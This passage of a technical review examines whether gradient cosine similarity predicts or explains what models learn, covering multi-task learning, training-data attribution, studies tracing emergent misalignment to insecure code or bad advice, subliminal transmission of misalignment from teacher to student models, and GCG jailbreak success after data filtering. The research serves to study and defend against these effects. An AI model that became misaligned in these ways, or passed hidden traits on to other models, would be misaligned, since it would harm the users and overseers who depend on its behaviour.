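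Models with many gradient conflicts usually performed poorly, for example early in training. Among runs and epochs with fewer conflicts, however, the number of conflicts did not correlate with performance. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes to predict, conflicts became more common towards the end of training while the loss kept falling. The growing share of noise in the gradients may explain part of this increase, because noise makes the signs of the cosines closer to random.

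On Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes, the count also depended far more on learning rate than on model size. The variance in the share of conflicts across learning rates was about 28 times the variance across model widths. Yet larger models generally gained more from joint training, and in some cases a larger model benefited where a smaller one did worse. Differences in conflict counts between runs with different learning rates would therefore mostly reflect the learning rates.

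Royer and colleagues did find the conflict counts for individual pairs of tasks somewhat informative. In DomainNet, which contains the same kinds of object in six visual styles, the quick line drawings conflicted unusually often with the other styles and were also an outlier in how joint training affected performance. This agrees with Zhang and Cheng's result, since both compare pairs of tasks within one set-up.

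A lack of shared examples also cannot explain all gradient conflict. Every photograph in CelebA has a label for all 40 attributes, so the objectives share every example, but the number of conflicts still rose during successful training.

### Changing the other tasks

Mueller and colleagues ran the most controlled test that counts against gradient conflict as a predictor of learning. They divided CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, into 20 tasks with five classes each. They picked three tasks as targets and trained each target alongside randomly chosen sets of other tasks, with 2, 5, 10 or 20 tasks in total. The tasks shared all but the last layer of ResNet18, a standard image model.

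At each epoch, they computed the cosine between the target task's gradient and the sum of all the tasks' gradients, averaged over 200 random batches. They compared it with three properties of training that earlier work had linked to performance on new data: the sharpness of the loss around the current parameters, the variation between gradients of different examples, and the size of the gradients early in training, as measured by the Fisher information.

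Lower gradient similarity was associated with worse values for all three properties, but it barely correlated with the target task's accuracy on new images. When the target task was recognising fish, the set of other tasks with the lowest similarity produced the highest accuracy, even though it had worse values than the other sets on all three properties.

The result is less decisive than it looks because the measure depends on the number of tasks. The summed gradient includes the target's own gradient. If K tasks have orthogonal gradients of equal length, the cosine between any one gradient and their sum is 1/√K. This is 0.71 with 2 tasks, 0.45 with 5, 0.32 with 10 and 0.22 with 20, even though no two tasks conflict. Low similarity may therefore partly indicate that the network trained on more tasks, and so on more images. More images could help it recognise fish even if they made optimization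 harder. In a separate comparison, training on all 20 tasks raised accuracy on fish by 3.5 points over training on fish alone, but lowered accuracy on fruits and vegetables by 8.8 points.

The experiment is still evidence against a common use of the measure, choosing which tasks to train on. A researcher who chose tasks by how closely the joint gradient followed the fish gradient would have rejected the best set. The experiment provides less evidence on whether the cosine between two tasks' gradients predicts how well they train together when the number of tasks is fixed, which is what Zhang and Cheng tested.

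### Plain averaging often does as well

If conflict between gradients were a major cause of poor results, removing it should help. Two studies from 2022 tested this against a more carefully tuned version of the ordinary method. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared PCGrad and several similar methods with simply adding the task losses. None consistently beat the plain sum on three image benchmarks or on Meta-World, where PCGrad had shown its largest gains.

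Kurin and colleagues think the original Meta-World baseline did badly because it lacked reward normalization, which puts the rewards from different tasks on a similar scale. They added it, along with a larger store of past experience and a penalty on large weights, both standard techniques in single-task learning. The plain sum then did about as well as the other methods on the 10-task set. On the 50-task set, PCGrad's average was slightly but not significantly higher. A run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad.

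Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, examined the whole trade-off between tasks by training models to translate English into both French and Chinese, varying the share of French examples from 10 to 90 per cent. The results traced a curve of the best French quality possible at each level of Chinese quality. Models trained with PCGrad and its competitors reached this curve but did not exceed it, so a suitable mix of data could match every one of them.

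For French and Romanian, where Romanian had far less data, one plain mix did better than all the special methods on new sentences in both languages. Xin and colleagues also found that trying only a few learning rates can make an ordinary method look like an improvement, because the resulting variation in scores was six to seven times as large as the variation between random seeds.

The PCGrad formula helps explain why plain averaging can match it. For two conflicting tasks, adding the projected gradients gives the same result as multiplying the original gradients by positive weights and adding them:

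weight on g_A = 1 − (‖g_B‖ / ‖g_A‖) cos φ

The weight on g_B has the same formula with the two gradient lengths swapped. For the earlier gradients (3, 4) and (5, −12), the weights are 2.32 on g_A and 1.20 on g_B. The PCGrad step is therefore a gradient step on a weighted sum of the losses, with about twice as much weight on A as on B. Setting the loss weights by hand can produce the same step.

When the gradients are nearly orthogonal, PCGrad barely changes the update. If they have equal lengths and a cosine of −0.02, PCGrad multiplies both by 1.02, which amounts to raising the learning rate by 2 per cent. This fits the results of Xin and colleagues, who tracked the weights that PCGrad and three other methods implied during training and found that they barely moved in most runs.

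Kurin and colleagues suggest that any remaining benefit comes from regularization, which reduces overfitting. When they removed other forms of regularization on CelebA, the special methods overfitted later than training on the plain sum, but stopping training on the plain sum earlier gave similar accuracy. They also tested GradDrop, which randomly drops gradient entries whose signs disagree between tasks. A version that dropped entries regardless of sign did almost as well, so resolving conflict was probably not why GradDrop worked.

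This is only a partial explanation. Mueller and colleagues also found that some of these methods left the training loss higher than it would otherwise have been, but this had little connection with which tasks improved.

Plain averaging has limits too. With fixed weights, it can miss some of the best trade-offs if the trade-off curve bends inwards, though Royer and colleagues saw no sign of this in their experiments. Finding good weights also takes a lot of compute when there are many tasks. But on DomainNet, their smallest model reached an average accuracy of 46.8 per cent with untuned equal weights and 48.0 with tuned weights, compared with 42.8 for PCGrad. They note that PCGrad's designers didn't intend it for one task in several visual styles. On CelebA, which is closer to its intended use, the three results were within about 0.1 points of each other.

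The comparison between methods doesn't settle whether conflict predicts performance, because conflict could predict it even if reducing conflict doesn't improve it. But the comparison does remove the strongest reason to assume that conflict matters, since the gains from PCGrad often disappear when the baseline is good.

### Evidence from language models

*PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured gradient cosines while training two language models from scratch. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on web text in six languages, and a 750-million-parameter model trained on English text from six sources. The cosines started high and fell over time. They seldom dropped below −0.1 between languages and stayed mostly positive between English sources. Gradients from related languages, such as English and German, were more closely aligned.

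With so little conflict to remove, PCGrad performed about as well as ordinary mixing. Conflict therefore can't explain much of the difference between data mixtures in this setting. Li, Deng and colleagues instead adjusted the mixture during training according to the length and noise of each source's gradient, which cosine similarity doesn't measure. In a 1-billion-parameter model trained on English and Hindi, this raised average accuracy on later tests by 7.1 per cent over the baseline.

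*Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning* finds that the gradients of different tasks tend to be orthogonal, and suggests measuring each task gradient's cosine similarity to the combined gradient instead. Roughly equal similarities may indicate that every task is contributing. Kurin and colleagues tested IMTL, a method that makes these similarities equal by design. It did no better than the plain sum on image tasks, and all its Meta-World runs crashed, so equal similarities don't guarantee good results.

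These findings come from pretraining and may not apply to fine-tuning, where the objectives can be opposed on purpose. For example, a safety loss and a set of harmful examples train a model to give different answers to the same request. This conflict is more like Ibrahim's reversed tasks than a mixture of English and German.

### When the cosine is a useful predictor

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they compare different things. The cosine predicts learning best when it is averaged over many steps and used to compare pairs of tasks trained with the same model, batch size, learning rate and number of tasks. It predicts poorly when used to keep a running count of conflicts during a single run or to compare runs with different settings. Harm can still occur when the cosine is near zero, as in Ding and colleagues' mathematics result. *Multi-Task Learning for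 Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) also found harm for two alloy properties whose gradients had a mean cosine of −0.0002.

Gradient cosine similarity can sensibly be used to decide which task combinations to try first. A researcher can train a sample of task pairs jointly and separately, check whether the cosine predicts the benefit of joint training, and then use it to rank the remaining pairs. The check should hold out whole tasks, not just pairs, because a task that appears in both sets makes prediction look easier than it is. It should also compare the cosine with a baseline that takes little compute, such as the correlation between labels. Zhang and Cheng averaged their cosines over the last fifth of training, and values from epoch 20 had a correlation of only 0.73 with the final ones, so an early reading may predict less well than their main result suggests.

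Even if the angle between the gradients reliably predicted how well a model learns each objective, that would not show that the angle was the cause. Two toxicity tests that respond to the same chemical process will tend to have aligned gradients, and joint training will tend to help the model learn both because each supplies data about that process. The shared chemistry could produce the whole correlation between alignment and learning. If so, turning one gradient towards the other would raise the cosine without adding the information that made joint training useful.

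## Why do aligned gradients not show what caused a behaviour?

Measuring how much a training signal causally contributed to a behaviour requires a second training run with that signal changed. Gradient logs usually come from a single run, so they can show only some form of correlation. Researchers in this field use "correlation" in three senses, none of which means causal contribution.

### Three meanings of "correlation"

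The gradient cosine is almost a correlation coefficient. If we subtract each gradient's mean from its entries before taking the cosine, we get the Pearson correlation between the two gradients. A value of 0.3 means that, in one model at one step, parameter changes that raise one loss tend to raise the other.

Correlation can also mean that, within a run, the trait loss falls fastest at the steps where the cosine is highest. For plain gradient descent, the first-order formula nearly guarantees this. If the learning rate and gradient lengths stay constant, the fall in the trait loss at each step is proportional to the cosine, so the pattern confirms the formula but is not separate evidence about causes. The pattern can also appear because the cosine and the speed of learning both decline during training. In the language models that Li, Deng and colleagues trained, the cosines started high and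 fell over time, as the speed of learning does in almost any run.

Zhang and Cheng found a correlation across runs between gradient cosines and the benefit of joint training. Such a correlation comes closer to showing a cause, because it compares different models, but those runs differed in much more than gradient alignment.

### The accounting identity

There is a better argument for reading causes from gradients, which adds up their effects over the whole run. Let L be the trait loss and θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_T the parameters after each step. The total change in L is the sum of its changes at each step:

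L(θ_T) − L(θ₀) = Σₖ [L(θₖ₊₁) − L(θₖ)]

This is exact for any optimizer. If the steps are small, each change is approximately tₖ·Δθₖ, where tₖ is the gradient of the trait loss at step k and Δθₖ is the update. Now suppose the update is a sum of parts, one from each source of training signal, and write u_{s,k} for the part from source s. Then

L(θ_T) − L(θ₀) ≈ Σₛ Σₖ tₖ·u_{s,k}

The credit of source s is the amount by which it lowered the trait loss, −Σₖ tₖ·u_{s,k}. The credits of all sources add up to approximately the total fall in the trait loss, and the approximation becomes exact as the steps shrink.

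With plain gradient descent, each source's part of the update is −η times its gradient. Adam makes the update harder to split by source, because the divisor for each parameter depends on the gradients from every source. Weight decay also counts as a source.

The identity is strong evidence about the run that happened. If the trait loss fell by 2 and one dataset has a credit of 1.9, then the updates from that dataset moved the model in directions that lowered the trait loss by 1.9. This is not a statistical association that could be a coincidence. An average cosine is much weaker evidence, because it leaves out the lengths of the gradients and the steps. But even the identity can't show that the dataset caused the behaviour, because that depends on what would have happened without the dataset, and every term in the sum comes from a run that included it.

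### TracIn: credit for single training examples

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) applied this accounting to individual training examples. Its method, TracIn, is a form of data attribution, the attempt to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data.

In the ideal version, training uses one example at a time. The influence of training example z on a test example is the total fall in the test example's loss over all the steps that used z. These influences add up exactly to the total fall in the test loss. Real training uses batches, and there is no obvious way to divide the measured fall among the members of a batch. Pruthi and colleagues therefore switch to the first-order version, in which each example's influence is a sum of inner products:

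TracIn(z, test) = (1/b) Σ η ∇loss(z)·∇loss(test)

Here b is the batch size, and the sum runs over the steps that used z. To avoid storing the parameters at every step, the practical version uses a few saved checkpoints.

The first-order approximation is accurate enough for small networks. In a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, the predicted and actual changes in test loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978. TracIn is also useful for finding mislabelled data. Pruthi and colleagues mislabelled a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, then ranked the training images by each image's influence on its own loss. The top fifth contained more than 80 per cent of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for two rival methods.

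Neither test involves retraining without an example, and TracIn doesn't define influence that way. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that the earlier methods it covers define influence by changes to the training set, whereas TracIn keeps the training set fixed and follows the model over time. The checkpoint formula also gives a score to an example that was never in the training set, so a high score doesn't show that the model saw the example. Pruthi and colleagues accept this score as an estimate of what the example would have done at those checkpoints, but they point out that the example had no effect on training.

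### Two sources that do the same job

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, which starts at 0. Source A, source B and the trait all have the same loss, ½(w − 1)². With a learning rate of 0.01, training on both sources moves w to 1 and reduces the trait loss from 0.5 to 0. The gradients of A and B are identical at every step, so each source gets credit for half of that reduction, about 0.25. The cosine between either source's gradient and the trait gradient is 1 throughout.

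Training again without A brings w to 0.99996 after 1,000 steps, and the trait loss is again practically zero. Removing B instead gives the same result. So when both sources are present, each ends training with perfect alignment and half the credit, but no causal contribution of its own. Without A, B's credit doubles to 0.5, because B now also produces the effect that A produced before.

A affects only the speed of learning, so the difference it makes to w depends on when w is measured. After 50 steps, w is 0.64 with both sources and 0.39 with one, and a researcher who stopped there would conclude that A had an effect without seeing that it was only on speed.

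Pruthi and colleagues argue that deletion is the worse measure in a similar case, where a training set contains near copies of an example. Deleting one copy is likely to change nothing, even though the copies together are influential. They are right that a single deletion can hide a joint effect, and in this example the two credits add up to the effect of removing both sources. But someone deciding whether to drop dataset A needs to know what happens without A, and a credit of 0.25 is the wrong answer to that question.

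### A source that makes another one work

The opposite error is also possible. Let the model have two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0, and let source B have the loss

L_B = ½(1 − ab)²

The trait is the behaviour that B trains, so L_B is also the trait loss. Its gradient is (−(1 − ab)b, −(1 − ab)a), which is zero at the starting point, so training on B alone never moves either parameter.

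Source A has the loss ½(b − 1)², which depends only on b. Training on A first raises b from 0 to 1 and leaves a at 0. During this phase, B's gradient is (−b, 0) and A's is (0, b − 1). Their inner product is zero at every step, and L_B stays at exactly 0.5. When training then switches to B, the first entry of B's gradient is nonzero because b is now 1, so a starts to rise and L_B falls to 0.

The accounting gives all the credit to B and none to A. But without A, the model would have learned nothing from B.

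| Example | Credit of A | Credit of B | Rise in final loss without A | Rise in final loss without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sources pull w to 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| A raises b, then B trains | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Credits have to add up to the total fall in the loss, which is 0.5 in both examples, but the effects of removing each source add up to 0 when either source is enough and to 1 when both are necessary. So no method of dividing up the total can match the effects of removal in general, however accurately it measures the inner products.

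Real networks start from random values instead of exact zeros, which makes the second example less extreme. If a and b both start at 0.001, B can learn alone, but at a learning rate of 0.01 it needs roughly 700 steps to bring ab to 0.5. After A has raised b to 1, B needs about 60 steps. A's credit is then about 0.001 out of 0.5, so the accounting still leaves out nearly all of A's effect on the speed of learning.

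### Early updates change later gradients

Both examples go wrong because removing a source changes every gradient computed afterwards. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, work with a formula that allows for this. They ask how a test loss at the end of training would change if one example were missing from one step, s, with all the later batches kept the same. For plain gradient descent, the change is approximately

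η t_T · [(I − ηH_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηH_{s+1})] g_s

Here g_s is the example's gradient at step s, t_T is the gradient of the test loss at the end of training, I is the identity matrix, and each H is the Hessian of the training loss at a later step. The product of matrices accounts for how all later training changes the effect of the update at step s. TracIn omits this product and takes only the inner product at step s.

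That product can shrink a push, enlarge it or change its direction. In the one-parameter example, each later step multiplies the push by 0.98, so about 0.004 per cent remains after 500 steps. In the two-parameter example, the Hessian of L_B links a and b, so a push on b alone becomes a push on a at the next step. An update with no first-order effect on a loss can therefore change that loss later. The formula is still an approximation for small changes, so it may be inaccurate for the removal of a whole dataset.

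Wang, Song and colleagues also show, using a common approximation to the Hessian, that later examples with similar gradients reduce an early example's influence. In their illustration, an early text about quantum computing matters less to the final model if training later includes many such texts, because the later texts teach the same thing and make the early one redundant.

They applied their estimate to a language model with 410 million parameters. Influence was high very briefly at the start, low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end. Their training experiments support the importance of the start. They selected batches by the cosine between each batch's gradient and the gradient on validation text, either throughout training or only at certain times. Selecting only during the first 4 per cent of training gave about half the improvement from selecting throughout.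 An average cosine over the whole run would give those early steps very little weight.

### Shared causes of alignment

Two gradients can also align for a reason unrelated to the behaviour under study, such as the format of the answers. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of format by rewriting the questions from five benchmarks, on subjects such as trivia, school mathematics and code, in seven answer formats. The formats fell into three classes: true-or-false judgements, a choice of four options, and structured text. This gave 35 datasets in which task and format varied independently.

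Gradients from datasets with different tasks but the same class of format had a cosine similarity of about 0.4, after a noise correction like the one Ji used. Gradients from datasets with the same questions but different classes of format had a cosine similarity near 0. Pairs that shared neither averaged −0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.008. The pattern held in eight models from four families, and at checkpoints throughout pretraining.

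Suppose a researcher measures a trait with multiple-choice questions. Any training data with multiple-choice answers will probably align with the trait gradient, whatever else the model learns from it. The alignment is real, because practice at answering with a single letter lowers the loss on such questions, but it isn't evidence about the trait. Kim, Jung and colleagues found signs of this in the published selections of LESS, a method that picks training data by gradient cosine. When the target was MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the share of letter answers was 3.7 times as large in the selected data as in the pool it came from.

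Shared tokens can have a similar effect. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and training on two texts that use the same tokens changes the same lists. Kim, Jung and colleagues left these lists out of their gradients for that reason, so their figure of 0.4 comes from the rest of the network.

A shared starting point can produce alignment too. Suppose a teacher model is a copy of the student after one small step on the trait loss, with gradient t. The student then learns to imitate the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs, using squared error. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the student's outputs on those inputs with respect to its parameters. To first order, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by −ηJt, so the student's imitation gradient is g = ηJᵀJt. Its inner product with the trait gradient is

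g · t = η‖Jt‖²

When a teacher and student share an initialization, the cosine similarity between their gradients can't be negative for any inputs, even random noise. A researcher should therefore expect some alignment from the start, and finding it doesn't show whether the effect is large enough to matter.

Subtracting what the gradients share can create a different problem. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared gradients for insecure code with gradients for the same code framed as educational, after subtracting their mean. Gradients from the same dataset were often aligned, while those from different datasets were often orthogonal or opposed. Giordani took this as a sign that the two framings push the model along different and possibly opposing paths, but added that this analysis alone is not definitive causal proof.

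If the mean was taken over both datasets together, subtracting it creates some of the opposition. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1, so two training steps that do nearly the same thing now look like opposites. Nadaf's uncentred measurements suggest that the shared part is large, since both kinds of code had a positive cosine with misalignment and the values differed by only about 7 per cent.

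### When the measured loss is not the behaviour

Even a perfect causal account of the loss used to measure a trait may not explain the trait. Suppose a researcher measures harmfulness by the total loss on a 200-token harmful answer, in which 10 tokens carry the harmful advice and 190 are ordinary English. A training source raises the log-probability of each ordinary token by 0.01 and lowers that of each harmful token by 0.1. The loss falls by 1.9 − 1.0 = 0.9, so the source gets positive credit for harmfulness even though it made the harmful advice less likely.

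In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) traced a violent answer about revenge to the training data of a model trained on misaligned opinions. The answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. Standard influence functions, which correct the gradient inner product for curvature, linked it to features of the training data such as legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. When they replaced the loss on the answer with the strength of an internal direction associated with "evil", the top features included historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality.

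Another remedy is to contrast good and bad answers to the same question, as Nadaf's misalignment margin does. This cancels only what the answers have in common, and benign chat still had a higher cosine with that margin than insecure code did.

### Tracing emergent misalignment to insecure code

*Follow the Gradient*, an October 2026 study, has several of these problems. It scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 matched examples of secure code by how similar their gradients were to those of misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. The gradients and the answers came from two models already fine-tuned on the insecure code.

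The AUC was only 0.604 for Qwen. For Mistral it was 0.865, so a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one about 87 per cent of the time. This is a strong association between insecure code and harmful answers, even though the two look nothing alike.

Gradient alignment is much weaker evidence about cause. The study does not report retraining either model without the high-scoring code. It repeated the measurement on the original models, before training on any insecure code, and found an AUC of 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral. So in Mistral, the alignment was absent at the start of the training that produced the misalignment and had appeared by the end. It may be a result of that training rather than evidence of how the code caused the misalignment.

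The study also doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, which is that text a model has fitted might produce similar gradients whatever it contains. The fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones, and the harmful answers were their own outputs. Running the same test on a model fine-tuned on the secure code would help to separate these explanations.

The result also depends on which answers and model the researcher uses. When the Mistral model scored the code against Qwen's harmful answers, the AUC was still 0.832. When the Qwen model scored it against Mistral's, the AUC was 0.247, so the secure code got the higher score about three times out of four.

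The study did retrain models in a separate experiment on general safety. It scored the 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, by their gradient similarity to unsafe answers, removed the top 20 per cent and trained new models on the rest. It then attacked the models with GCG, which adds an optimized string of characters to a harmful request. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

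| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by an AI judge | 20% removed by gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

This is causal evidence because removing that fifth of the data made the models harder to attack, while removing a random fifth mostly did not. In the largest model, though, random removal accounted for 2.0 of the 4.7 points.

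The experiment provides weaker evidence about why those examples mattered. The filter removed 39 per cent of WildJailbreak, a part of the dataset that includes refusals of harmful requests, so a high score doesn't mean that an example teaches compliance. More filtering wasn't better either, since removing 40 per cent of the data for the small Llama model brought the success rate back up to 39.0. The experiment also didn't involve insecure code, so it can't supply the evidence missing from the emergent-misalignment result.

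### Comparing attribution with retraining

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also checked gradient scores against known causes in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value, so the model could have learned each fact only from the documents that stated it. They then counted how many of those documents each attribution method ranked at the top.

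Gradient cosines, plain inner products and TracIn found less than 35 per cent of the right documents in every setting. A simple search for shared words did much better. EK-FAC, which corrects for curvature, found 70 per cent when one document stated each fact and 45 per cent when 50 did. Some of that decline may be reasonable, because deleting one of 50 documents would probably change little. The effect of adding distractors, documents that looked like the test questions but had nothing to do with the facts, is harder to justify. They reduced the score of another method, TRAK, to almost zero.

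Yu, Wang and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the usual gradient is the gradient of the token's log-odds multiplied by 1 − p, which is only 0.01 when p = 0.99. Once the model has learned a fact, the words that taught it therefore contribute almost no gradient, and most of the document's gradient comes from its other words. Using the log-odds instead, and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, raised the share found by plain inner products from 1 to 100 per cent in one of the hardest settings.

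They also retrained models on a different collection of facts after removing the documents each method ranked highest. At the largest removal, accuracy fell by 7 per cent for plain inner products and 30 per cent for EK-FAC. With both corrections, it fell by 23 and 46 per cent respectively. All these methods compare gradients, so the differences show how much a causal conclusion can depend on how the score is calculated. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) retrained from scratch and found that removing the examples its own method selected raised the loss more than removing those chosen by word search or by two other attribution methods.

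For emergent misalignment, Kowal and colleagues did the retraining that *Follow the Gradient* did not. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four datasets, including one of insecure code, in which half the examples were harmless. Training on the full insecure-code set gave an "evil" score of about 1 out of 100, while training on just the highest-scoring examples gave about ten times that. This shows that the selected examples can produce the trait, but not that they were necessary in the original run, which produced very little of it.

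Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, ran the most thorough test of gradient cosines. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They scored each example with EK-FAC and by the cosine between its gradient and a gradient that contrasted misaligned answers with aligned ones. Then they removed part of the data and retrained 12 times for each condition, varying the initialization and the order of the examples.

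Removing the 20 per cent of examples with the highest EK-FAC scores lowered misalignment to about 40 per cent, and removing the 20 per cent with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55 per cent. Removing a random 20 per cent barely changed it. Selecting examples by gradient cosine worked nearly as well as using the EK-FAC scores. The scores therefore contain causal information that a classifier of harmful text mostly missed. They worked best on the model that produced them, and between some pairs of models the scores for the same examples were negatively correlated.

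Paulo and colleagues also tested whether being better at identifying bad data means being better at finding the data that contribute most to misalignment. They mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. The classifier separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than removing those the classifier ranked highest. The AUC in *Follow the Gradient* also measures how well bad data are separated from good, so even a perfect value would not have shown which examples did the most harm.

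Even a good ranking of training examples is less informative when many of them can teach the same behaviour. Training on a random 5 per cent of the bad advice made the model slightly more misaligned than training on the full dataset did, and models trained only on low-scoring examples still became misaligned. Removing the top-ranked fifth of the data left about eight-ninths of the misalignment, because the remaining examples could teach it too.

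## What did removing the aligned component show in the subliminal learning experiment?

In April 2026, Kitkana and Arora kept all the training data but removed the component of each training gradient that was aligned with the gradient of an unwanted trait. Removing examples instead would have taken away everything those examples teach. The trait disappeared, and they concluded that the alignment had helped cause it. Few experiments test so directly whether a tiny gradient cosine matters. But removing the aligned component may also have damaged the part of the network that expresses the trait, which would weaken the evidence for their conclusion.

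### Learning a trait from unrelated data

The experiment is a small version of subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described the effect in language models in *Subliminal Learning*. They prompted a teacher to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and discarded any output that broke the strict number format. They then fine-tuned a student from the same base model on the remaining lists, and its preference for owls rose substantially. Misaligned teachers passed on misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

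The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a starting point. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because both came from the same checkpoint. This suggests the numbers carry a pattern specific to one model's parameters rather than a hidden meaning that any model could learn.

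### What the theorem guarantees

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a student that starts with the same parameters its teacher had before training. If the student takes one small enough gradient step towards matching the trained teacher's outputs, on any inputs, that step cannot move its parameters away from the teacher's.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives a short version of the argument, similar to the earlier example of a shared starting point. The inner product of the student's step with Δ can't be negative because it is proportional to ‖JΔ‖², where J is the matrix of derivatives of the imitated outputs with respect to the parameters.

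But it can be close to zero if the imitated outputs barely depend on the parameters that changed. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students to match only the teachers' outputs for handwritten digits. With small convolutional networks, the students picked up almost none of the confusion. With a narrow fully connected network, the student made this mistake about 41 per cent as often as its teacher.

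The theorem does not settle what happens at later steps, because moving the student closer to the teacher may not lower the trait loss. Let x and y be the differences between the student's two parameters and the teacher's. Suppose the trait loss is ½x² − xy + ¾y², which is lowest at the teacher, and the imitation loss is ½x². At x = 1 and y = 2, the trait gradient is (−1, 2) and the imitation gradient is (1, 0). Their inner product is −1, so a small imitation step moves the student closer to the teacher but raises the trait loss.

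This can't happen on the student's first step if the teacher has taken only one small step on the trait loss, as in the earlier example. But it could happen if the teacher has trained for hundreds of steps, and J also changes as the student's parameters change. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether alignment lasts through a real training run.

### The digit experiment

Kitkana and Arora used a digit classifier from Cloud and colleagues. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units and 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on 50,000 labelled images of handwritten digits, using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random parameters and trains on 60,000 images of random noise, matching only the teacher's three extra outputs, so its training includes no digit images or labels.

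The trait is the ability to recognise digits. The trait loss is the student's error on 10,000 labelled digits that the teacher did not train on. Each student trains for five passes through the noise images, or about 295 steps, using Adam.

Across 100 random seeds, the students reached an average accuracy of 55.28 per cent, where guessing would give about 10. Individual runs ranged from 26.31 to 76.04 per cent. The inner product of the trait gradient and the training gradient was positive on 78.1 per cent of steps, and their mean cosine similarity was 0.0075. The trait loss fell fastest early in training, when the two gradients were most aligned.

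If all steps were plain gradient steps of equal length and the trait gradient stayed constant, 295 steps at that cosine would lower the trait loss as much as 2.2 steps directly against the trait gradient. If alignment explains the trait, a small movement in that direction must be enough to take the network from 10 to 55 per cent. The cosine somewhat understates the agreement, because only the trait loss uses the weights and biases of the ten digit outputs.

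### The result of the projection

Kitkana and Arora then trained students with the one-sided projection described earlier, which changes the training gradient only when it is aligned with the trait gradient. They also tested liminal training, a defence that weakens early alignment without removing it.

| Training | Final accuracy, mean ± standard deviation | Trait loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.28 ± 10.48% | Falls, fastest at the start |
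| One-sided projection | 10.14 ± 1.33% | Rises markedly |
| Liminal training | 48.97 ± 9.63% | Falls slowly at first, then faster |

The paper plots the cosines for the projected runs but doesn't give averages. The cosine stayed slightly positive before projection and close to zero afterwards, which the projection formula guarantees.

This looks like strong evidence that the trait needed the alignment. Across 100 seeds, removing a component that averaged less than 1 per cent of the gradient's length in ordinary training seems to have reduced accuracy from 55 per cent to the level of guessing. The student still learned to match the three extra outputs, so the projection didn't simply break training. Its distillation loss, which measures how well it matches those outputs, followed a curve that looked the same as in ordinary training. On this reading, the alignment was tiny but persistent, and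 removing it affected only the trait.

The unchanged distillation loss only modestly supports the last part, since removing such a small component barely affects that loss. The curve rules out a general failure of training, but it can't show that the projection's only effect on the network's digit outputs was to stop the student from learning.

### Why did the trait loss rise?

With the projection, the trait loss rose markedly, so the students got worse at digits than they had been before training. If the projection had only blocked learning, the loss should have stayed near its starting value, which is about 2.3 (ln 10) for a network that gives all ten digits equal probability. Kitkana and Arora note that once the projection has removed the first-order effect, the trait loss depends on higher-order terms such as curvature. They don't discuss the explanations below, which follow from their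 published formula and settings.

One possible cause of the rise is that the one-sided projection keeps the gradient components that hurt digit recognition. If the cosines in the projected runs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.0075, and 21.9 per cent of them are negative, they would average about −0.0012 after projection. The gradient would then push away from the trait about a sixth as hard as it had pushed towards it. That could explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it. The paper reports no two-sided projection, which would remove the harmful components too. If the loss stayed flat and accuracy stayed at chance in such a run, the case for alignment would be much stronger.

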